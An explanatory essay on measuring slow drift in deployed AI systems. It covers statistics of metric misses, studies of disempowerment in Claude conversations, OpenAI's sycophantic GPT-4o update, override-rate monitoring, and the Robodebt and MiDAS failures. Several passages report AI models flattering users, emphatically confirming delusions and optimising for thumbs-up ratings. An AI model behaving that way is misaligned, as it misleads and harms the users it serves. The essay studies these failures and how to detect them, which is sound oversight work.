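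Measures of human flourishing are still undeveloped, according to the workshop participants and papers behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, and few operators have built them into their monitoring. According to one of the papers, little is known about measuring well-being inside organisations. In another, the question is how an incident report could capture harm that falls on thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. Structural drift would cause this kind of harm. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of looking where data are easy to find, which would explain why ratings are so often used as a proxy for well-being.

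### Four misses in a row

Here, a metric repeatedly underperforms if it falls short of its target in four successive quarters and the average shortfall over those quarters exceeds two standard errors. The operator has to set the target before the first quarter and measure the metric the same way every quarter, on a comparable random sample of users.

The second condition is there because runs of misses are common. If the users' true average equals the target, each quarter's result is as likely to fall below it as above. Four misses in a row then have a chance of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. With ten independent metrics, the chance that at least one misses four times in a row is

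1 − (15/16)¹⁰ = 48 per cent

Over three years rather than one, a single metric has a 30 per cent chance of producing such a run at some point, and ten independent metrics have a 97 per cent chance. Real metrics are rarely independent, since people who feel lonely also tend to be less satisfied with their lives. For ten metrics that tend to rise and fall together, the one-year chance is between 6 and 48 per cent. Their misses also tend to occur together, so a single chance fluctuation can look like confirmation from several sources.

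Counting misses also ignores their size. Suppose the advice company surveys 400 new users each quarter, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The quarterly average then has a standard error of 1 point, and the average over four quarters has a standard error of 0.5. With a target of 60, two invented years could look like this:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Average shortfall |
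|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small misses | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 0.3 |
| Larger misses | 59.1 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 1.1 |

Both years contain four misses. By chance alone, the average shortfall would be at least 0.3 points in more than a quarter of years, but at least 1.1 points in only about 1 year in 70.

The rule can also be too lenient. If the true average is 59, each quarter has an 84 per cent chance of missing the target, so all four miss only about half the time. One good quarter in a bad year is therefore weak evidence that users are fine.

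Even clear, repeated underperformance shows only that well-being scores are too low, which may have been true since launch. To show drift, the company has to compare the scores with the system's own baseline, for example with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart.

Setting the target after a good start causes a different mistake. Managers might use the best of the first four quarters as the target because the service has already reached it. But even if the service's underlying performance stays the same, there is an even chance that all of the next four quarters will miss that target, because the best of the eight quarters is equally likely to fall in either half.

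### The recovery that would have happened anyway

Companies tend to intervene after a bad quarter, and the next quarter is usually better. Part of that improvement is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

Suppose the advice company revises its assistant whenever the quarterly average falls below 58.5. If the true average stays at 60, the quarters that trigger a revision will average about 58.1, and the quarters after them about 60. On average, a revision will therefore seem to raise the score by about 1.9 points even if it does nothing. This effect, regression to the mean, can also hide drift. If the true average fell to 59 just after the bad quarter, the company should still expect a gain of about 0.9 points, which it would probably credit to the revision.

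The same thing happens to individual users, because many people look for advice when they feel at their worst. If the general average is 60 and the correlation between a person's scores three months apart is 0.7, a group that averages 30 on joining should later average

60 − 0.7 × (60 − 30) = 39

That is a 9-point rise without any help. A company that compares its users' scores before and after joining could advertise this rise as a benefit, even while its advice got worse.

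The remedy is to give the revised assistant to a random half of users. Without the revision, both halves would rebound by about the same amount, so a lasting difference between them suggests that the revision worked. If the company can't split users this way, it should at least leave out the bad quarter and compare several quarters before it with several quarters after the revision.

### A year of conversations with Claude

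Measuring signs of harm in logs has revealed one of the few public trends that resemble structural drift. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic, so the study had access to data that outsiders can't obtain.

The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these problems, on a four-level scale from none to severe. Claude's confirmation of a delusion about a government plot counts as severe potential for distorted beliefs. The potential for distorted value judgments is severe when users systematically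 hand their moral judgment to the AI, and the potential for distorted actions is severe when they let the AI make many of their decisions.

A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the rest. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe grades for value judgments and actions were rarer. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 severe belief cases a day at the 0.076 per cent rate.

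Risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In the belief cases, Claude often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, using words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user built on each answer. Claude seldom invented falsehoods.

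Signs of actual harm were less common than signs of potential harm. Users appeared to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have acted in ways that didn't fit their values in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because a person who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so.

Claude's ordinary conversations are not kept long enough to show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic stores for longer. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

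### The trend and the six premises

Chance (premise 3) is the easiest explanation to dismiss. If the interactions were spread about evenly across the months, each month had more than 30,000, and a monthly rate of 5 per cent would have a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point.

The judge (premise 2) is also fairly reliable. The same model graded every month with the same instructions, so the standard didn't get stricter during the year. Over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a weak test on a four-level scale, because the trend depends on the line between mild and moderate. The judge could also have reacted to the style of newer Claude models rather than to their advice.

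Premise 4 is partly true. High-risk topics took a growing share of the rated conversations, which alone would raise the overall rate. But the rate also rose within the high-risk topics, so the change in topics can't explain the whole trend. The users within each topic may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation, became much more common. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives got that much harder in a year. They suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or that vulnerable users may have supplied more of the ratings. Greater disclosure could raise the measured rate even if Claude's advice and its effects stayed the same, because the judge can only grade what users reveal.

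Premise 1 is the weakest. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and their reasons can change as the model improves. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations are troubling and 480 are complaints about ordinary mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints, 760 rated conversations remain, and the troubling share rises from 4.0 to 5.3 per cent even though the number of troubling conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and the rated sample can't rule it out.

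On premise 5, the rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. It happened gradually over several months, so the new models can't be the only cause. The new models may also have attracted different users or led existing users to confide more. Anthropic could narrow down the causes by sampling conversations from late 2024 and having both the old and the new models respond to the user's last message in each.

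Premise 6 is doubtful because the potential for harm is not the same as actual harm. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer of 2025, but they fell again towards the end of the year. The most reasonable conclusion is that troubling conversations became a larger share of those that people rated, and that topic alone doesn't explain the increase. That would justify an investigation at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish that Claude drifted.

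### Why ratings can reward harm

If Anthropic had used user ratings as its well-being metric, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion about these conversations. For all three kinds of potential, conversations with a moderate or severe grade had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, which suggests that the users didn't notice.

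The exception was conversations where users seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values. Users rated these well below average. The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the study identified these cases partly by expressions of regret. A user who has just written "I should have listened to my own intuition" is unlikely to click the thumbs-up. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

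Training on such ratings could slowly push a model in the wrong direction. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in a standard preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 test prompts likely to elicit troubling replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model choose among the answers. The share of troubling answers it chose changed little when it had more to choose from. The preference model therefore neither strongly encouraged harmful replies nor reliably prevented them.

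*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

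The GPT-4o update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response, released the update on 24 and 25 April, and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

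This was a sudden change that lasted a few days, so it was an incident rather than structural drift. It shows that a release can score well on user satisfaction even though its own developer soon judges it harmful. OpenAI noticed the change within a weekend partly because it was so large. If a developer gave user ratings slightly more weight in each of a dozen updates, the model might move just as far without users seeing a difference on any one weekend.

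### Rates of distress

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (users), suicidal thoughts or intent (messages) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
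| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates reflect who uses ChatGPT at least as much as how ChatGPT affects them. A person in crisis may have been in crisis before opening the app, so the first two rates are closer to a measure of the problems users already have than of ChatGPT's effects. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is harder to separate from the product.

The same publication reports that the updated GPT-5 gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's guidelines than the version of 15 August did. Judging the replies is difficult, and clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The reduction is a change in the system's behaviour and doesn't show that users fared better, because nobody measured what happened to them afterwards.

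The rates could show a trend in well-being only if OpenAI measured them repeatedly in the same way, and the company warns that future figures may not be comparable. At rates this low, a small change in the detector's errors could easily look like a change in users. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives no new rates but reports better test results, including a 50 per cent improvement in safe responses to long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

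That update addresses a weakness in most log analysis. A user may reveal a harmful intention in one conversation and ask a harmless-looking question in another, so ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes on serious risks from earlier conversations. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they could not have detected such a pattern.

Raw counts can mislead because they rise with the number of users even when rates stay the same. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.15 per cent was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that weekly users passed 900 million by February 2026, and its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that they passed a billion by September. At the same rate, the count would have grown to 1.5 million with no change in ChatGPT or in the average user.

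MentalHealthBench is a set of realistic test conversations that OpenAI developed with more than 80 mental health experts. OpenAI built it partly because most mental health evaluations had focused on emergencies, so less was known about everyday conversations. A slow decline in the quality of advice would be most likely to go unnoticed in those everyday conversations.

### What trials can add

Logs can't show how people would have fared without the system, which is why randomised trials matter. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one and published it in 2025. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for about a month, and the researchers also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Voice mode made no difference to the outcomes. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the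 worst mental and social outcomes on average.

The trial did not assign people at random to heavy or light use, so it cannot show that heavy use harmed them. Lonely or distressed people may have used ChatGPT more. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes how hard it is to establish cause here, and blames part of the gap in knowledge on companies that share little data. He also reports the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei's idea of "relational drift", in which people adopt a chatbot for work or errands and gradually start asking it for life advice. If that is common, heavy users differ from light ones in what they ask as well as how often.

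Even so, the finding is a serious problem for anyone who treats engagement as a sign of well-being, because the participants with the most hours of use had the lowest well-being.

Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of sustained use from late 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being, even though people in the Luettgau trial readily followed the AI's personal advice. High satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that users are better off, although the lack of benefit isn't evidence of harm.

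A month is also too short to detect slow harm. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' well-being by 3 points a year on the 100-point scale, compared with similar people who don't use it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a one-year trial would need about 700 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. After four weeks, the difference would be less than a quarter of a point, requiring about 120,000 people per group. A short trial can detect large, quick effects, but an operator worried about drift needs to follow fewer people for much longer.

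### Who decides what is good for the user

Judging an assistant by well-being metrics assumes that someone other than the user may decide what counts as doing well. An adult who talks to an assistant for hours, rates it highly and lets it write her messages has made a choice. She knows her own life better than a researcher with a questionnaire does, so overruling her ratings with an outside metric can seem paternalistic.

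Sharma and colleagues accept much of this objection. They treat values as personal, don't regard deference as harmful in itself, and grant that high ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also acknowledges that no single default personality can suit 500 million people.

One of the study's test conversations supports the objection. A tired user with a deadline, who has not eaten by the afternoon, asks the assistant to decide what he should do. One reply tells him to stop work and eat, and the study classes it as supporting disempowerment. Another gives much the same advice but adds that he knows his situation better, and the study classes it as avoiding disempowerment. Many people in his position would prefer the blunter reply, and it's hard to see how it would leave them worse off.

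The best reply to the objection comes from users who change their minds. In about 50 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues summarise, people sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote. An operator that counts such cases as failures is applying the users' own later judgment. Regret is imperfect evidence, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves when the reply is unkind. But if regret became more common while the kinds of request stayed the same, the increase would be hard to dismiss as an outsider's opinion.

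Regret is much less useful for false beliefs, because most users who adopted them kept believing them. The objection is still weak here, because a man who asks whether his colleagues are spying on him wants to know if it is true, so accuracy is part of what he asked for.

The objection is most persuasive for value judgments, such as whether a friend deserves forgiveness. No fact settles such a question, and Sharma and colleagues found no sign in the December conversations that users later rejected a judgment they had taken from Claude. An operator should be slow to call these conversations failures merely because the assistant gave an opinion. In an acute crisis, however, Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of the user's independence, and few people would object.

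An operator can respect users' judgment and still look beyond their first reaction. The advice company could ask a random sample of users, a month after a conversation, whether they would still want the advice they received. Suppose 90 per cent of conversations get a thumbs-up all year, but the share that users regret a month later rises from 10 to 20 per cent. Only the later answers would show this decline by the users' own standard. About 200 answers from each period would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The company would still need to check a sample of conversations for accuracy, because users who remain deceived will say they are satisfied.

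## Gaps between what people expected and what happened

Many AI systems affect people who never use them. When a benefits office turns down an applicant on an AI system's advice, neither the applicant nor the manager who bought the system is a user, so a survey of users would miss both. Premise 6, that the metric tracks what people care about, has to hold for them too. One way to test it is to compare what each group expected with what it got.

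An expectation here means something that a person wrote down before the outcome, such as a target in a business case, an impact assessment or an answer to a survey. The gap is its distance from the logged result. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that recommends a decision on 1,000 applications a month, and a caseworker accepts or changes each recommendation. Before launch, the office asks three groups what they expect:

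| Group | Expected before launch | Logged in the first year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Decisions within 10 days | 7 days | 3 days better |
| Caseworkers | 5 hours saved a week | 1 hour saved | 4 hours worse |
| Applicants | At most 3% of refusals wrong | 6% wrong | 3 points worse |

If the office asked only its managers, it would call the system a success. Combining the gaps into one score would hide part of the applicants' loss behind the managers' gain, even though the faster decisions may have caused that loss. The office should therefore report each gap separately and track it over time. A gap of 3 points from the first month means the system never met the expectation, while a gap that grows from 0 to 3 points may indicate drift.

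The office cannot measure how far a result is from a vague hope such as "fair treatment", so it has to turn such hopes into constraints of the kind Basir proposes. A lender might, for example, cap the difference between two groups' rates of wrongful rejection.

### Why memory is a poor substitute

In 1975 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth described an experiment in which students estimated the chances of possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

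People tend to remember their expectations as closer to the result than they were, which makes the gap look smaller. For example, applicants might expect 3 per cent of refusals to be wrong but find after a year that 6 per cent are. If they then remember expecting 5 per cent, the gap appears to be 1 percentage point instead of 3. When a system drifts slowly, remembered expectations can shift with it, so the gap may never look large. Someone with a grievance may instead remember a promise that nobody made, which makes the gap look larger.

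Written expectations can still be unrealistic, because managers who want approval for a project have a reason to promise too much. The first gap may therefore mostly reflect an optimistic business case. Later changes in the gap are more informative, because the promise stays the same.

### What each signal counts

Few operators survey every group before launch, but most have some record of people who disagreed with a decision.

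| Signal | What it counts | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recommendations that the responsible human changes or rejects | Errors that reviewers miss, and corrections they make outside the system |
| Appeals and reversals | Decisions that people contest, and those that a tribunal or senior official overturns | People who never heard of the decision, missed the deadline or couldn't face a hearing |
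| Complaints | Problems that people report | People who have given up, fear the agency or don't know that it wronged them |
| Promised and realised benefits | The distance between the business case and the accounts | Costs to others, such as days that a claimant spends finding old payslips |

The people missing from these counts are often those the system treated worst, such as creditworthy borrowers whom a lender refuses and never hears from again.

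A reversal rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. Suppose 100 people appeal and 40 of them would win. If the agency concedes 20 of the strongest cases before the hearing, the tribunal hears 80 cases and reverses 20. The reversal rate drops from 40 to 25 per cent, although the agency's original decisions are no better.

### When overrides fall from 12 to 4 per cent

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers change 12 per cent of the recommendations in January and 4 per cent in December. If all their changes are justified,

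override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong · share of wrong ones that caseworkers catch

Several very different years would produce the same fall:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share caught | Override rate | Wrong decisions that reach applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 15% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
| The system improved | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| Caseworkers stopped checking | 15% | 27% | 4% | 11% |
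| Some of both | 8% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| The system drifted and checking collapsed | 20% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

The fourth row seems especially plausible. The system makes about half as many errors as it did in January, but caseworkers who rarely see an error check less carefully, so slightly more wrong decisions reach applicants.

Blind re-review can distinguish between the two extreme cases, in which either the system improved or caseworkers stopped checking. The office draws 100 accepted recommendations at random from December and gives the files to experienced caseworkers, who see neither the recommendation nor the first decision. About one of the 100 should be wrong if the system improved, and 11 or 12 if caseworkers stopped checking. An office that treats five or more errors as a sign of poor checking would mistake one case for the other less than 1 time in 100. Careful reviewers also disagree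 about difficult files, so a third person should settle disputes, and the batch should include some of January's files for comparison.

The office tests the caseworkers directly by planting 50 deliberately wrong recommendations in the ordinary queue and counting how many they catch. They should catch about 40 if they check as well as they did in January, 25 in the mixed case and 13 if they have largely stopped checking. Airports run a similar test by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of luggage. The planted cases should concern invented applicants, so that a missed error harms nobody, and they should resemble the system's real mistakes. Obvious errors would make the caseworkers look more careful than they are, and too many planted errors would put everyone on alert.

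Dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors caught then gives the AI system's error rate. If caseworkers catch 27 per cent of planted errors and override 4 per cent of recommendations, about 15 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the same as in January. The AI system has not drifted, but the staff are part of the deployed system and now catch fewer of its errors, so applicants receive nearly four times as many wrong decisions.

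### The "AI epidemiology" proposal

Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording overrides in a standard form so that institutions can find patterns across thousands of cases. An institution might then learn where AI advice goes wrong without understanding the model's internal workings, much as John Snow traced cholera to contaminated water without knowing about the bacterium.

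Each case becomes a record with eight fields. Three hold the expert's request, the AI's recommendation and the AI's reasons for it. A language-model judge adds three ratings: how much harm a wrong answer could do, whether the recommendation follows the institution's policy, and whether evidence supports the reasons. The last two fields record whether the expert overrode the recommendation and, if so, the "corrective option", which is the revised version the expert submits.

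In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI recommends rejecting a mortgage application because the applicant has a short employment history. The judge marks this reason as poorly supported. The expert overrides the reason and adds that the applicant has recovered from a past bankruptcy, and the AI changes its recommendation to conditional approval. If experts keep replacing rejections with conditional approvals in similar cases, the institution learns what they prefer as well as how often they disagree with the AI.

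So far, Tempest-Walters has tested little more than whether the judge gives the same scores twice. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57 treatment plans two times. The plans covered 19 fictional rheumatology cases, with one plan per case from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The policy scores matched in 84 per cent of cases and the evidence scores in 81 per cent, which meets the paper's standard for good repeatability. The harm ratings matched in 88 per cent, but this is weak evidence of repeatability because 52 of the 57 plans received the highest rating.

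The judge's scores could be consistent and still be wrong. It scored the specialists no better on evidence than GPT-3.5 and slightly worse than GPT-4. Tempest-Walters attributes this to the specialists' brief explanations and their use of evidence outside the guideline that the judge consulted. Later studies still need to test whether the judge agrees with independent experts and whether low scores predict harm to patients. The test also included no live expert overrides, because the override fields came from the published treatment plans.

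The proposal also has weaknesses as a drift detector. Experts see the judge's scores before they decide, so a judge that became more lenient could by itself lower the override rate. Tempest-Walters acknowledges this influence and does not use overrides to validate the scores. The corrective option stays empty when an expert accepts the output, so if a doctor accepts a plan and then prescribes something else, the log does not record the change. The paper suggests monitoring scores with a rolling window, which can miss slow drift for the same reason a rolling baseline can.

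### What workers wanted from AI

Employers seldom record what staff want from a tool before introducing it. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to use public reports to reconstruct the gap between what staff wanted and what happened. They took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news stories, and used GPT-5 to pick out 286 that happened at work.

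Separately, 202 workers and 197 developers rated what an AI should be like for 171 tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical. The language model then found 482 occurrences of these tasks across 214 incidents, counting each task once per incident. For each occurrence, it judged which traits the AI had shown and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite traits.

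In 179 of the 214 incidents, or 84 per cent, the AI showed a trait that workers did not want and that apparently contributed to the incident. The most common mismatch, in 59 per cent of the affected task occurrences, was a system that gave basic answers where workers wanted precise ones. In legal work, a frequent problem was imaginative systems inventing court cases. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74 per cent of the affected occurrences to developers' preferences, although their counts, 293 of 378, give 78 per cent.

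These figures don't establish that mismatched traits cause most incidents. The study has no comparison group of tasks that went well, where the same mismatches might be just as common. Twelve pairs of traits give many chances to find a mismatch, and it is easy to call a system imprecise once it has failed. The researchers agreed closely with the model's labels, but they measured that agreement on the same 100 incidents they had used to find its errors and revise two of its three sets of instructions.

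The preferences also came from survey participants, not from the people in the incidents, and many of the incidents probably happened before the survey, so the preferences are not expectations in the sense used here. The developers surveyed had not necessarily built any of the systems that failed, either. An employer could avoid both problems by asking its own staff the same twelve questions before it introduces a tool and every six months afterward.

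### Robodebt

Official inquiries into two government systems describe gaps that lasted for years while reversed decisions and complaints accumulated. Both systems applied fixed rules rather than modern machine learning.

In May 2015, the Australian government announced welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering overpayments. The scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. The Commonwealth Ombudsman explains that if someone didn't respond or left gaps, the system filled in the missing income with a fortnightly average from the tax data.

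Averaging misstates fortnightly income when earnings are uneven. Suppose a casual worker's tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, but she earned all of it in the first six months and then lived on benefits. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing. The system could then demand repayment of benefits she was entitled to.

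Centrelink's automated debt recovery system started in July 2016, according to The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017). *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) cites early reports that about 20 per cent of its notices were wrong, or 4,000 of the 20,000 sent each week. The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts from November 2016 to March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. If the reported error rate held throughout, that was roughly one complaint for every 260 wrong notices. Some people will have complained elsewhere, but the Ombudsman's count is still a poor guide to how many notices were wrong.

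Tribunal appeals were a much clearer warning. From 2016, tribunal members rejected debts calculated by averaging in 431 cases and accepted them in 114, according to a royal commission count reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department kept averaging and did not appeal against the rulings. An appeal would have taken the cases to a level of the tribunal where they became public, so not appealing also kept the rulings out of public view.

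The department's appeals manager told the commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (*Official never read key robodebt ruling*, The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. Sorting the decisions by subject would have turned up only a few averaging cases a week. The manager also admitted that she had not read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful.

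In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's planning, testing and risk management. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that the investigation also concluded that the system could calculate debts accurately and did not find many more discrepancies than the old manual process. A discrepancy is a mismatch between two records, so finding a similar number doesn't show that people owed the money.

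In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations from 2017, which aimed to make the system more usable, transparent and fair. A department can make all these improvements and still send out false debts. Seven months after the report, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

Under the budget's standard, a false debt counted towards the savings if someone paid it. The New Daily reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020, the government decided to reduce all averaged debts to zero. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such savings estimates. It also called for better ways for frontline staff to report problems and a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior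 officials.

Inattention was only part of the reason for the delay. In the preface to the commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

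### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched its automated system, MiDAS, in October 2013. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs among the system's goals. An agency could serve most customers faster and at lower cost while accusing others of fraud without good evidence.

The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to the state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges sided with the agency in 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud. They upheld the accusation in 8 per cent of fraud appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

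Appeals alone could not reveal how many people the system had wrongly accused, but the agency later re-examined the cases that nobody had contested. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for October 2013 to August 2015:

| Who made the original finding | Cases never appealed | Fraud findings reversed |
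|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages amount to about 44,000 reversed findings among people who had never appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified some people, so they had no fair chance to appeal.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The second row also gives reason for caution about human review, because the agency later withdrew nearly half of the accusations in cases that investigators had handled. Investigators may have received harder cases than those the computer handled alone, so comparing the two rows does not show how much their checks helped.

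One judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS as early as April 2014, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The same report describes a data import fault that often led the system to accuse people based on incomplete information. MiDAS ran for almost two years without active human oversight, and the agency did not promise until autumn 2015 that employees would double-check its findings.

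Some judges who raised the alarm apparently met resistance. *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency*, a Detroit Free Press story that survives as a forum repost, says that agency managers repeatedly complained about critical judges to a senior official, who then pressured the judges. If the account is accurate, the agency treated the judges' criticism, its most informative signal, as a nuisance.

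### Wrong from the start

Robodebt's main fault, income averaging, was constant rather than the result of drift. Holmes calls the method "patently unreliable", and it was as unreliable in 2016 as in 2019. A chart that used the scheme's first months as its baseline could therefore have stayed flat, but early appeals could have shown that false debts exceeded a written limit. MiDAS also failed early, but the agency's review combines nearly two years of cases, so its figures cannot show whether the errors became more common.

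These cases are still relevant to drift because it would have to be detected from the same signals. Officials who ignore a tribunal that rejects four out of five contested debts are unlikely to notice a reversal rate rising by one percentage point a year.

### When failures become the standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described one way organisations stop noticing gaps between what they expected and what happened. She studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. The engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. When an early flight came back with a damaged ring, they investigated, decided there was still a safety margin, and accepted the risk. After later flights they found more damage and judged it against what earlier flights had survived. Each tolerated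 failure became part of the new standard, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

The benefits office could do the same without anyone deciding to lower its standards. Its written limit is 3 per cent of refusals. Managers might accept 3.4 per cent in the first quarter because the system is new, then 3.9 per cent because it is only half a point more, and within two years treat 6 per cent as normal. They would be using a rolling baseline, judging each figure against recent ones instead of the written limit.

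Vaughan's idea explains only part of Robodebt. In her account, the engineers followed their organisation's rules and hid nothing, whereas Holmes found concealment in Robodebt. A written limit helps people who have gradually forgotten what they once expected, but when officials hide the results, someone outside the organisation needs access to the log.

Expectations may also change for good reasons. If parliament requires an interview with every applicant, a ten-day target may become impossible, and the longer wait should not be counted as drift. Caseworkers who hoped to save five hours a week may have guessed wrong. Holding everyone to their first guess would encourage people to promise as little as possible.

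A useful test for changing a target is whether the reason would have persuaded people before the target was missed. Suppose the office wants to raise its limit on wrong refusals from 3 to 6 per cent. If its only argument is that the system's rate is 6 per cent, it is normalising the failure. If it re-examines old files and finds that caseworkers working alone had the same rate, the original limit was unrealistic, and the system is no worse than what it replaced. Even then, the office should first consult the applicants' representatives, who may reasonably answer that 6 per cent was always too high.
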